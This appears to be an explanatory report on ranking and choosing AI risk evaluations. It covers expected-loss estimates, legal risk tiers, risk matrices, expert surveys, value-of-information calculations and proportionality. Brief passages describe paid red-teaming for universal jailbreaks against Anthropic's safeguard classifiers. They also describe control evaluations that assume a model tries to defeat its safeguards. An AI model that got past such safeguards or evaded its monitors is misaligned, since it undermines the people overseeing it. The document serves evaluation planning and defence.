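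The shop and the hospital can check their estimates within months, but nobody can check the 1 in 10,000 estimate for catastrophic misuse that way. A planner might accept that it could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, which would put the expected loss anywhere between $100,000 and $1 billion. That range runs from one-fiftieth of the dosage assistant's expected loss to 200 times as much.

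The order therefore depends on the least certain number in the table, the probability of catastrophic misuse. Catastrophic misuse and the dosage assistant would swap places if that probability fell below 1 in 20,000, which is only half the central estimate. The refund assistant's figures would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 for its risk to match the dosage assistant's, so refining them would not help to rank the three.

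The expected loss can also be much higher than the central estimate. If a planner considers probabilities of 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 equally plausible, the expected loss is the average of $100,000, $10 million and $1 billion, or about $337 million. Nearly all of it comes from the worst case. Even a 1% chance that the true probability is 1 in 100 adds $10 million, as much as the central estimate itself. The catastrophe's rank therefore depends mainly on how much weight the planner gives to the top of the range, where there is least evidence.

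The planner's easiest option is to write the swapping point next to the estimate. "Is it more or less likely than 1 in 20,000 a year?" is easier to answer than "How likely is it?", and experts who disagree about the exact figure may still agree on whether it is above or below that point.

Splitting the uncertain number into parts also shows which part a test could help estimate. Suppose ten groups a year would like to cause the catastrophe, each has a 1% chance of making a serious attempt with the model's help, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000. If each of the three numbers could be off by a factor of about 4.6 either way, their product could be off by the factor of 100.

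Evaluating the model only helps estimate the chance of success. Even if an evaluation removed all doubt about that number, the risk estimate would still range from about $465,000 to $215 million, which includes the dosage assistant's $5 million. To determine which use poses the greater risk, the planner would have to learn more about the groups.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, treat this kind of uncertainty as normal. They write that estimates for rare or new catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad range. They recommend building in a margin of safety and assessing the impact in words as well as in numbers. For example, a planner might rank the catastrophe as if its probability were 1 in 1,000, giving an expected loss of $100 million.

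A margin of safety ranks poorly understood scenarios higher because their risk estimates span a wider range. A planner could therefore put almost any speculative danger at the top by being unsure enough about it. Planners can limit this by fixing the rule in advance, such as ranking every scenario by a figure they think has a 10% chance of being too low, and by requiring a plausible path to harm before giving a scenario a number. Some ties will remain, but they matter less than they seem to, because planners need not test the largest risk first if no result would change what anyone does.

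### Legal tiers

The numbers above were invented, but real planners need a source for theirs. The easiest is a judgement that a government has already made. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. *AI Risk Assessment*, by Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, describes the tiers as they stood in the draft of May 2023. The draft banned some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It placed systems for hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure in the high-risk tier, along with safety components of products such as medical devices. It put chatbots in the limited tier, which mainly requires openness about the use of AI, and spam filters in the minimal tier.

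The US government applies a single risk threshold to its own agencies' uses of AI. Under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, a use is "high-impact" if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must follow minimum practices for such uses, including testing before deployment.

Under the EU's tiers, the dosage assistant would probably count as high-risk and the refund assistant as limited-risk, which matches the calculation. The tiers don't cover catastrophic misuse, because it isn't offered as a product. The EU handles that kind of danger separately, through its code of practice for general-purpose models.

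Novelli and colleagues object that the tiers depend mostly on a system's technology and area of application, and leave out how the hazard interacts with the people it affects. A program that sorts applications for summer jobs at one café is in the same area as one that screens a million applicants for a national employer, so the law can be too strict for the first or too lenient for the second.

Their remedy comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which breaks risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. In a flood, these are the water, the number of people in its way, how many of them need help to leave, and the quality of the rescue service. For the dosage assistant, the hazard is a wrong dose, the exposure is the number of patients, newborns are especially vulnerable, and the pharmacist is part of the response. Deployers could use such an assessment to argue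 that their system does not belong in the high-risk tier.

Looking up a use's tier is still much easier than estimating its risk, and an organisation cannot quietly adjust the tier to suit its budget. Tiers show which uses need some testing by law, but they don't help a planner choose between two uses in the same tier, and a large organisation may have dozens of uses in one tier.

### Risk matrices

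Organisations that want a finer ranking often draw a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other and a rating in each cell. The matrix below uses bands that a company might choose and shows where the three scenarios fall.

| How often it happens | Under $1,000 each time | $1,000 to $1 million each time | Over $1 million each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 times a year | Medium (refund assistant) | High | High |
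| 1 to 100 times a year | Low | Medium (dosage assistant) | High |
| Less than once a year | Low | Low | Medium (catastrophic misuse) |

All three scenarios are rated medium, although their expected losses are $50,000, $5 million and $10 million. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised this loss of detail in a 2008 mathematical analysis of risk matrices. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

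Cox also showed that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order. In the grid above, a fault that occurs 200 times a year and costs $2,000 each time is rated "high", with an expected loss of $400,000 a year. The dosage assistant is rated "medium", although its expected loss is more than 12 times as large. A planner who funded the high risks first would therefore fund the fault before the dosage assistant.

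These errors get worse when frequent harms tend to be small and rare ones large. According to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, a random ranking is then better than the matrix. A small example shows how this can happen.

A simple risk matrix might have two bands on each side, divided at a 50% chance per year and at $50 million. It would rate a risk with a 65% chance of costing $10 million as "medium", because the risk is likely but not severe. The expected loss is $6.5 million. It would rate a risk with a 37.5% chance of costing $37.5 million as "low", because both figures fall in the lower band, but the expected loss is about $14 million. If every risk on the list has a percentage and a cost in millions that add up to 75, as these two do, every "low" risk has a larger expected loss than every "medium" one. The matrix then gets every comparison between a "low" and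 a "medium" risk wrong, whereas ranking them at random would get about half right.

Few real lists are that bad, but lists of AI risks do tend to range from common, small harms to rare, enormous ones, which is the pattern that causes the problem. Ratings also can't be added together, because there is no rule for how many low risks equal a medium one. A company with 300 low-rated uses therefore cannot tell whether together they matter more than its one high-rated use.

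Defenders of matrices can argue that they are quick to fill in and get engineers, lawyers and doctors to discuss the same list. Finer scales also reduce the errors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes another group's proposal for a ten-level matrix whose bands span orders of magnitude. If each band covers a factor of ten, and the planner adds the two band numbers to get a score, risks with the same score differ by less than a factor of 100. The three-by-three grid has no such limit. But a planner who uses the finer scales has already roughly estimated both quantities and might as well multiply them.

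### Asking experts

Many of the risks can't be estimated from records because none exist, so the estimates usually come from the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive exercise of this kind on AI, with 272 experts from 37 countries and three rounds between September and November 2025.

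The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years, a period the researchers thought was short enough to judge from current trends and long enough for AI to change substantially. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody takes further measures against AI risks, then assuming that governments and organisations take cost-effective ones. These were the five risks with the highest average severity.

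| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive pressure on developers and states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

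Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and none fell below 5% even with measures. These figures are alarming if taken at face value, but they are much less useful for ranking the risks because the averages are almost the same. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but the 95% confidence intervals for the highest and lowest in the table (17% to 26% and 9% to 18%) still overlap.

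The ranking also depended on how the question was asked. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to pick the three risks that concerned them most, over-reliance on AI came eighth, but it was twentieth by severity. People may choose what is on their minds, or they may care about something that the severity scale does not capture. A planner who wants a ranking from experts should ask in more than one way and distrust any order that changes with the question.

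There are good reasons to think the probabilities are too high. The experts specialised in AI risk, some had volunteered, and each rated only risks within their own expertise. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which domain experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting did. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse event, with 800 million deaths. However, Saeri and colleagues report that their results were within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. The method cannot show whose estimates are right, so a factor of ten is also a reasonable estimate of the remaining uncertainty.

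"Catastrophic" also covers very different events. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. An expert who gives cyberattacks and weapons a 21% chance of catastrophe may be thinking of a very bad year of ordinary cybercrime or of a pandemic, and the two call for different tests.

A planner also cannot copy the percentages directly into the formula, because they cover every AI system in the world and every path to disaster within a category, whereas the planner is assessing one system and one scenario. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, or 460 times the 1 in 10,000 used for catastrophic misuse in the worked example. The survey is better suited to checking a list for omissions than to estimating probabilities. It also gives a rough idea of where to look for risks.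 The experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors, and in health care they were most worried about privacy, discrimination and over-reliance.

How far to trust experts' risk estimates depends on the evidence available to them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cybersecurity, where a panel can consult decades of breach reports, with biological weapons, where it has to reason about attacks that have not occurred. The paper recommends panels that include experts on weapons programmes and biodefence, as well as biosecurity experts who can interpret test scores. If a planner asked only AI researchers, they could answer confidently about the model but would have to guess about everything else.

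### Quantitative risk models

Saeri and colleagues asked for one judgement on each broad risk. SaferAI's approach is to break a single scenario into many small judgements and let a computer combine them. For each of its nine cyber scenarios, the expected annual harm is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The first two numbers make up exposure, so this is the formula from the worked example with exposure split into two. Because the four numbers are multiplied together, if AI raises each by 50%, the expected harm goes up about fivefold.

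Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so they calculated its chance of success by multiplying together the chance of each step given success in the one before. They first set the model's values for a world without useful AI, using historical data that experts reviewed. Then they estimated how these values would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular tasks from two security benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

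For one scenario, ransomware against small firms, the researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their differences and answered again. Each round required 50 estimates, ten at each of five levels of AI ability. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. Finally, they drew random values from all the ranges many times (Monte Carlo simulation) to get a range for the total.

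The AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. Which of the four factors contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks raised the expected harm further. Models have improved considerably since October 2025, so a planner today should probably look at both sets of results.

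In the two remaining scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the harm, though this is probably partly an artefact. Claude predicted that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is at least arguable, but it also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the historical ones. Such ranges lower the average even if the best guess stays the same, because they give less weight to very high values, which raised the worked example's average far above its central estimate.

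In the ransomware scenario, Claude's probability estimates differed from the human experts' by 6% on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase was at times more than ten times Claude's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but consider them useful for setting priorities. Even the priorities may be unreliable, because if Claude underestimates quantities but not probabilities, scenarios where AI mainly adds attackers will rank too low against those where it mainly helps attacks succeed.

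Other simplifications shift the risk estimates in different directions. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI, without safeguards, and that defenders do not improve. They also require people to estimate averages, which is hard when a few attacks cause most of the damage.

In comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post about the project, one critic guessed that it would be better to describe the AI system to experts and ask them directly how likely an attacker is to succeed with it. A reply from SaferAI said that some experts had found a benchmark task irrelevant to the step they had to estimate, and that the team was adding other evidence, such as simulated networks and incident trackers. The critic has a point about accuracy, but a direct answer is out of date as soon as a better AI model appears, whereas updating a SaferAI risk model takes only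 the new benchmark scores.

The project is most useful to an evaluation planner for revealing a gap in testing. Phishing showed the largest increase in the study, but that figure is based on tests of a different skill, because neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people). A planner worried about phishing should therefore build or buy a test of persuasion before running Cybench again.

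Using a world without AI as the baseline is also worth copying. Suppose the catastrophe in the worked example has a chance of 1 in 12,500 a year without the model and 1 in 10,000 with it. The model adds 1 in 50,000, so it contributes $2 million to the expected loss, less than the dosage assistant's $5 million. The $5 million needs the same correction, since nurses also make dosing errors without the assistant.

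Murray and colleagues designed the method to extend to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but they do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. They also point out that a numerical estimate can be proved wrong, unlike a word such as "significant". If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly statistics stay flat, the model needs revising.

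Few planners need to go this far. A shop can multiply three numbers from its own records in an afternoon. A hospital should probably add an event tree and ask its pharmacists. Months of expert time make sense when a developer or government faces a scenario that might cost billions and has no records to consult.

### Harms without a price and harms to a few people

Expected losses have to be expressed in a common unit. Murray and colleagues measured all harm in dollars, although cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm and deaths. Saeri and colleagues instead described each level of severity separately for ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, civil rights and democratic norms. They avoided pricing these harms but still had to compare them. They concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, though both count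 as catastrophic on their scale.

Pricing each failure can imply a value for a human life that nobody chose. Suppose one of the dosage assistant's ten harmful failures a year kills a patient. At $500,000 per failure, all ten total $5 million, so the death is valued at no more than that. US agencies often value a life at more than $10 million when they weigh the cost of a safety rule. With their figure, the dosage assistant would rank level with or above catastrophic misuse.

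When people are unwilling to price a harm, a planner can ask what price would change the ranking. Suppose the refund assistant gives two customers' new addresses to their violent former partners each year. Each case would have to count as $2.5 million of harm for the scenario to match the dosage assistant. People then only have to decide whether the harm is above or below that figure. If they cannot agree, the scenario belongs near the dosage assistant on the list.

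The planner must also decide whose losses count, because the people who plan the tests are rarely the ones who get hurt. When the assistant wrongly refuses a $50 refund, the customer loses the money and the shop keeps it, so a shop that looked only at its own accounts would see no risk. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with them.

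A total also doesn't show how unevenly a harm is spread. The refund assistant's $50,000 could mean that 1,000 customers lose $50 each, or that 100 customers lose $500 each because the assistant keeps misunderstanding them. Suppose customers who write in imperfect English account for 10,000 of the million uses and suffer 500 of the 1,000 failures. Their failure rate is 5%, about 100 times everyone else's, but the overall rate is still 0.1%.

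Giving the group its own entry on the list, with its own failure rate and a limit on that rate that does not depend on the total, works better than multiplying the group's losses by a fairness factor. Even ten times $25,000 is far less than $5 million, so the multiplier would hardly help. To measure the group's failure rate, the shop needs enough test cases in imperfect English, and a random sample of 1,000 requests would contain only about ten.

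## Ranking evaluations by what their results would change

A test reduces harm only if somebody acts differently because of its result, so a planner can't decide which tests to run first from a ranking of risks alone. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant and will have a pharmacist check every dose, whatever the assistant's error rate. Measuring that rate more precisely would protect no patients, even if wrong doses are the hospital's largest risk. A test for a smaller risk could do more good if the hospital has not yet decided how to handle that risk.

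*Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluators state which decisions their results will inform and which outcomes would trigger which actions, such as redesigning the model or monitoring it more closely. Results can also inform decisions other than whether to launch. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of a test on one debugging task, which helps developers fix a weakness in a coding agent but may not justify delaying its release.

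### The value of information

The value of information is how much having a test result beforehand is expected to improve a decision. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, credit the general definition to work in statistics and decision theory by Blackwell in 1953 and by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) measures the value of a signal by how much it could reduce expected loss if people used it optimally. A result is worth less than this if people ignore or misread it.

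Suppose a developer can pay C for safeguards that fully prevent a loss of L, which will otherwise occur if the model is dangerous. The chance that the model is dangerous is p, and C is smaller than L. Without a test, the developer chooses the cheaper of two options, paying C for certain or accepting an expected loss of p × L. With a perfect test, it pays C only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × C. Therefore

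value of a perfect test = min(C, p × L) − p × C,

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts.

Real tests miss some dangerous models and raise false alarms about some safe ones. After each result, the developer revises the chance of danger and again chooses the cheaper option:

value of an imperfect test = min(C, p × L) − [P(alarm) × min(C, a × L) + P(clear) × min(C, b × L)].

Here a is the chance that the model is dangerous if the test raises an alarm, and b is the chance if the result is reassuring. No test is worth more than a perfect one, so a planner can reject any test that costs more than a perfect test is worth, without knowing how accurate it is.

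### Two risks, one test

In this example, risk A might be that a model helps with a biological weapon, and risk B that it helps with fraud. All amounts are in millions of dollars. The imperfect test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 50% | 10% |
| Loss if it is dangerous and has no safeguards | 1,000 | 100 |
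| Expected loss without safeguards | 500 | 10 |
| Cost of safeguards | 10 | 10 |
| Lowest expected cost without a test | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost with a perfect test | 5 | 1 |
| **Value of a perfect test** | **5** | **9** |
| Expected cost with the imperfect test | 10 | 3.7 |
| **Value of the imperfect test** | **0** | **6.3** |

Risk A is 50 times larger than risk B, but a perfect test is worth more for B. Without a test, the developer would buy safeguards against A. There is a 50% chance that a perfect test would show these to be unnecessary, for an expected saving of 50% × 10 = 5. For B, that chance is 90%, for an expected saving of 90% × 10 = 9.

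The imperfect test is worth nothing for A because the developer would buy safeguards even if the model passed. Of 1,000 models like this one, 500 would be dangerous, and 100 of those would pass the test, along with 450 of the safe ones. A model that passes still has a 100 in 550 chance of being dangerous, or about 18%. The expected loss without safeguards is then 182, far above their cost of 10.

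For B, 100 of the 1,000 models are dangerous. The test raises alarms about 80 of those and 90 safe models. After an alarm, the chance of danger is 80 in 170, or 47%, and the expected loss of 47 justifies the safeguards. The test clears the other 830 models, of which 20 are dangerous. Their chance of danger is 2.4% and the expected loss is 2.4, so the developer skips the safeguards. On average, it spends 17% × 10 = 1.7 on safeguards and loses 2% × 100 = 2 to missed dangers, a total of 3.7 instead of 10.

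The test could change the decision about A only if a reassuring result brought the chance of danger below 1%, the point at which the expected loss (1% × 1,000) equals the cost of the safeguards. If the test clears 450 safe models, it must clear no more than about 4.5 of the 500 dangerous ones, so it would have to catch about 99.1% of them. Even a test that caught 99.5% would be worth only about 2.

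For risk A, a clean result has to be 99 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, but in the 80% test it is only 4.5 times as likely. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to reach a given ratio. If a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100 prompts and a model counted as safe does so for 1 in 200, the developer would need about 910 prompts with no harmful answers. If both rates were a thousand times lower, it would need about 919,000, well above the 100,000 that Kaur's main example treats as the feasible maximum.

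Better attacks can provide more evidence than extra prompts. Kaur also considers a hypothetical red-team campaign, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If two independent campaigns both fail, that result is 81 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, just short of the ratio risk A requires. A third failure raises the ratio to 729. The success rates are invented, but the example shows why a planner should ask how well a test separates safe models from dangerous ones before making it longer.

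### From capability tests to safeguard tests

The safeguards in the example work fully, but real ones can fail, and this changes which test is worth most. If there is a 20% chance that the safeguards against A have a flaw that would let half the loss through, the expected loss from the flaw is 20% × 50% × 500 = 50.

If a safeguard test would find the flaw 80% of the time and repairing it costs 5, the developer would expect to spend 16% × 5 = 0.8 on repairs and lose 4% × 50% × 500 = 10 to an undetected flaw. The test reduces the expected cost from 50 to 10.8, so it is worth 39.2. A capability test with the same 80% catch rate was worth nothing, and a perfect one was worth only 5. Planners who presume that a model is dangerous should therefore move effort from testing its capabilities to testing its safeguards.

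*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections before determining whether the model needed them. The protections are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tasks, so Anthropic could not rule out that it needed them. Anthropic also observed that the closer a model is to needing the protections, the longer it takes to determine whether it does.

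Anthropic then tested the protections themselves, which used separate AI models to monitor conversations and block dangerous biological information. It paid outsiders to find "universal jailbreaks", prompting strategies that reliably get past the protections. It started these tests on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that did not need the protections. Anthropic says that starting early let it refine the measures before it needed them. The testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic identified fixes for the weaknesses they revealed.

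Capability tests were still useful because Anthropic had to determine whether Opus 4 needed the next, stricter level of protection. It concluded that the model did not. Anthropic also said it might remove the new protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Removing them would save some computing and stop the filters from occasionally blocking legitimate requests, which corresponds to the saving of 5 in the example.

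OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model across the threshold. It gave GPT-5 the same precautionary classification.

Some of the agent's capability tests could hardly have affected that choice. For example, it did no better on 350 virology questions than earlier models, all of which already beat the average human score. The experts who tested whether the agent could help design new biological threats did not give it a Critical rating, but their test was more useful because that rating would have called for stricter measures.

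Once a developer presumes that its model is dangerous, outsiders mainly need to know whether the safeguards are good enough. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the release, faults OpenAI for not saying whether it had put its High security controls in place, and adds that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim that it had.

Researchers had expected capability tests to become less useful. One argument for a model's safety is that it is incapable of serious harm, and *Safety Cases* (2024) rated such arguments as weak for more advanced systems. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, predicted these arguments would fail within a year. He was roughly right about biological risks at these two companies.

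Redwood was developing control evaluations, in which testers assume that the model is trying to defeat its safeguards, and the testers work out strategies it might use. Planners can run these without knowing how often the model would try. But Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that tests of countermeasures were still rudimentary, so moving effort to them also means developing better ones.

Presuming that every risk is dangerous would be wasteful. A developer that did this for 40 separate risks like B would spend 400 on safeguards. If it tested for each one instead, its expected spending and losses would total 148, excluding the cost of the tests.

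### Decisions by other people

A natural objection is that test results have uses beyond a developer's release decision. UK AISI argues that independent evaluations also benefit governments and the public by checking companies' claims. Mayne points out in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that evaluations influence which threats researchers study and which projects get grants. A misleading result can therefore draw money away from more serious problems.

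A test that is worth nothing to the developer may still be valuable to someone else, which is a good reason to include other people's decisions in the calculation. Suppose a regulator believes there is a 10% chance that models of this kind pose risk A, and could require safeguards across the industry at a cost of 100. The probability is the same as for B, but the cost of safeguards and the potential harm are both ten times larger. The 80% test is therefore worth 63 to the regulator, but nothing to the developer, who thinks the danger is more likely and has already decided on safeguards.

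The kind of accuracy a test needs depends on who has to be convinced. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes Righetti's proposal to design tests that would unambiguously persuade policymakers and the public to take steps such as pausing development. Such tests must raise very few false alarms. In the example, an alarm about B raises the estimated chance that it is dangerous to only 47%, so an official who requires 90% would not act on it. To meet that threshold, the test would have to wrongly flag only 1% of safe models instead of 10%.

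Miotti and Wasil, cited in the same review, argue instead that developers should have to provide evidence of safety. Under that rule, reassuring results have to be convincing, and missed dangers matter most, as they did for risk A.

Results can also affect later decisions. Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 3.7 did not trigger stronger protections for that model, but they showed some improvement on weapons-related tasks, which helped persuade the company to prepare those protections for its next model. Because a planner could defend almost any test by saying that it may be useful someday, it is reasonable to require planners to name the later decision, who will make it, and roughly when.

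### Guessed probabilities

The calculation also needs numbers that nobody knows well. Kaur notes that the rates of harm for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are contested and largely unmeasured. A planner can check how much this uncertainty matters by repeating the calculation with different numbers. For risk B, the results are:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Value of a perfect test | Value of the 80% test |
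|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 2.65 |
| 10% | 9 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 8 | 3.6 |
| 40% | 6 | 0 |

If the chance of danger is 1%, an alarm raises it to only 7.5%, which does not justify the safeguards. At 40%, the developer would keep the safeguards even after a reassuring result, as it did for risk A. The test has some value if the chance is between about 1.4% and 33%, so the planner only has to judge whether the chance falls in that range.

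For risk A, the corresponding range is 0.13% to 4.3%, so the test would still be worth nothing even if the 50% estimate were ten times too high. The conclusion about A is therefore much more reliable than the exact value of 6.3 for B. B is also a favourable case, because a test helps most when the safeguards cost exactly as much as the expected loss, as they do at 10%.

The test's accuracy is uncertain too. If it caught only half of the dangerous models, its value for B would fall from 6.3 to 3.6, and a developer who believed the 80% figure would trust reassuring results too much. Planners should therefore treat calculated values as rough, and be wary of using them to choose between two tests whose values are close.

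### Unwelcome results

Information never has negative value for someone who bears all the losses and can ignore the result. Developers are often in a different position. Suppose a developer would bear only 5% of the loss from risk B, and other people the rest. Its own loss would be 5, so it would not pay 10 for safeguards even if a perfect test showed that the model was dangerous. No test is worth anything to this developer, although the 80% test could be worth 6.3 to society.

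If a regulator required safeguards after every alarm, the developer would have a reason to avoid testing, because it would expect to pay 1.7 for safeguards and reduce its own losses by only 0.4. Competition can make this worse. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) warns that while testing is voluntary, rivalry between companies may discourage them from adopting strong methods.

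Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening findings about new capabilities do well in the media, which pushes outside evaluators to prioritise them. An evaluator might therefore keep running capability tests after the developer has decided to apply safeguards.

A developer may justify skipping a test by saying that the result "would not change the decision". This is a good reason if the developer will apply safeguards whatever the result, but a developer that will release the model without safeguards whatever the result can say the same thing. Anyone reviewing a plan should therefore ask what the unchanged decision is and who would be harmed if it were wrong.

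Before testing, developers can also commit to how they will respond to the results. A call for research proposals from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes "if-then commitments", under which developers promise specific actions, such as pausing training, if a model reaches a certain level of capability. These commitments make a result harder to ignore, but they depend on accurate tests, and a developer could avoid its obligations by choosing weak tests. Letting an independent body choose some of the tests would reduce that problem.

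### Published uses

Few published works use the value of information to choose AI evaluations, and the clearest example concerns business projects, not the safety of frontier models. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what a company should pay for a pilot project, then estimates the value of the particular pilot the company could run.

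One of Srivastava's examples is an AI agent that would issue refunds by itself. In a trial run, the agent makes decisions but pays nobody. The trial cannot show whether the agent would save money, so it has no value for that question. But it does show how often the agent makes mistakes, which helps the company decide whether to let it handle real payments. His data are synthetic, so the method still needs testing in real companies.

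Zhang and Esposito prove, within a simple model, that evaluating a deployed agent has no value if repairs cannot depend on the results. They also studied a company whose AI agent interviews job applicants. Reviewers scored 2,611 interviews between March and August 2026, and new findings arrived about every two weeks. The company made only three changes to the agent's production code that affected its behaviour, and no entry in its record of code changes cites an evaluation finding.

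The evaluations may still have been useful, since the company may have saved up repairs for a few large updates. Reviewers also noticed a serious decline in a test version that was never released, but the records do not show whether their scores were the reason it wasn't. A company that wants to know whether its evaluations are worth the money could start by recording which finding prompted each change.

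Work on frontier models uses related ideas but measures other things. Bova and colleagues present their model as a way to think about the value of information from dangerous-capability tests. They calculate how far the tests underestimate danger and how late the tests detect that a model has crossed a threshold, but not how much the results would improve decisions.

UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that keeps running an evaluation while its results are uncertain and stops once they are precise or stable enough. This can save compute, but the tool could still use many runs to measure risk A even if no realistic result would lead the developer to remove the safeguards. Planners should therefore drop such tests before deciding how precise the results of the remaining ones need to be.

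## Choosing how thorough each evaluation should be

Once planners know which tests could change a decision, they can decide how much to spend on each. To find out whether a model could help hackers, they could ask it 200 multiple-choice questions in an afternoon, or have it attack a copy of a company's network for a week. The week-long attack would reveal much more, but planners who tested every risk that way would run out of money after the first few.

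### Proportionality

European Union law requires public authorities to be proportionate in what they demand of people and companies. A measure must be suitable (it helps achieve a legitimate aim), necessary (no less restrictive measure would work as well) and balanced (its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit). Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to such models. Officials who ask for a particular test therefore need a way to tell whether it is proportionate.

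*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies the three legal conditions to AI tests. Half of its 22 authors work for the European Commission, although the Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) says they wrote in a personal capacity.

A suitable evaluation tells the planner enough about the risk to be worth running. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria. The evaluation should be realistic, so a hacking test should include the incomplete information and untidy systems that a real attacker faces. It should be sensitive enough to register meaningful changes in ability, which rules out saturated tests, on which every new model scores close to 100%, and tests so hard that every model scores zero. It should be specific to the risk, for example by testing a skill that an attacker needs at some step of the attack. It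 should also be rigorous, measuring what it is supposed to measure and giving consistent results. All four are matters of degree, and the paper leaves regulators and scientists to decide case by case how much is enough.

An evaluation is necessary if the planner could not learn at least as much from a less burdensome one. Suppose a planner can choose among four tests for the same hacking risk, and all four wrongly flag the same share of safe models.

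| Evaluation | Cost per model | Share of dangerous models caught |
|---|---|---|
| A: multiple-choice questions | $500 | 60% |
| B: 50 short tasks, graded automatically | $3,000 | 80% |
| C: the same 50 tasks, graded by experts | $8,000 | 80% |
| D: an attack on a realistic network | $40,000 | 95% |

The planner can drop C, because B catches as many dangerous models for $5,000 less. A, B and D remain, because each catches more dangerous models than any cheaper option. They form a Pareto frontier, a set of options in which getting more of one thing always means giving up some of another. If the planner requires a test to catch at least 70% of dangerous models, A drops out too.

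The choice is between B and D. If ten of 100 models are dangerous, B catches 8 of them on average and D catches 9.5. Using D instead of B on all 100 costs an extra $3.7 million, or about $2.5 million for each additional dangerous model caught. That is worth paying if an undetected model could help criminals shut down a power grid, but not if it could only help them deface websites.

Real tests are harder to compare because several things affect their informational value. One test may be more realistic and another more consistent, and both scores contain measurement error. If expert grading raised C's catch rate to 82%, the planner would have to judge whether the extra two points were real and whether they mattered. Mougan and colleagues accept that this judgement depends partly on values.

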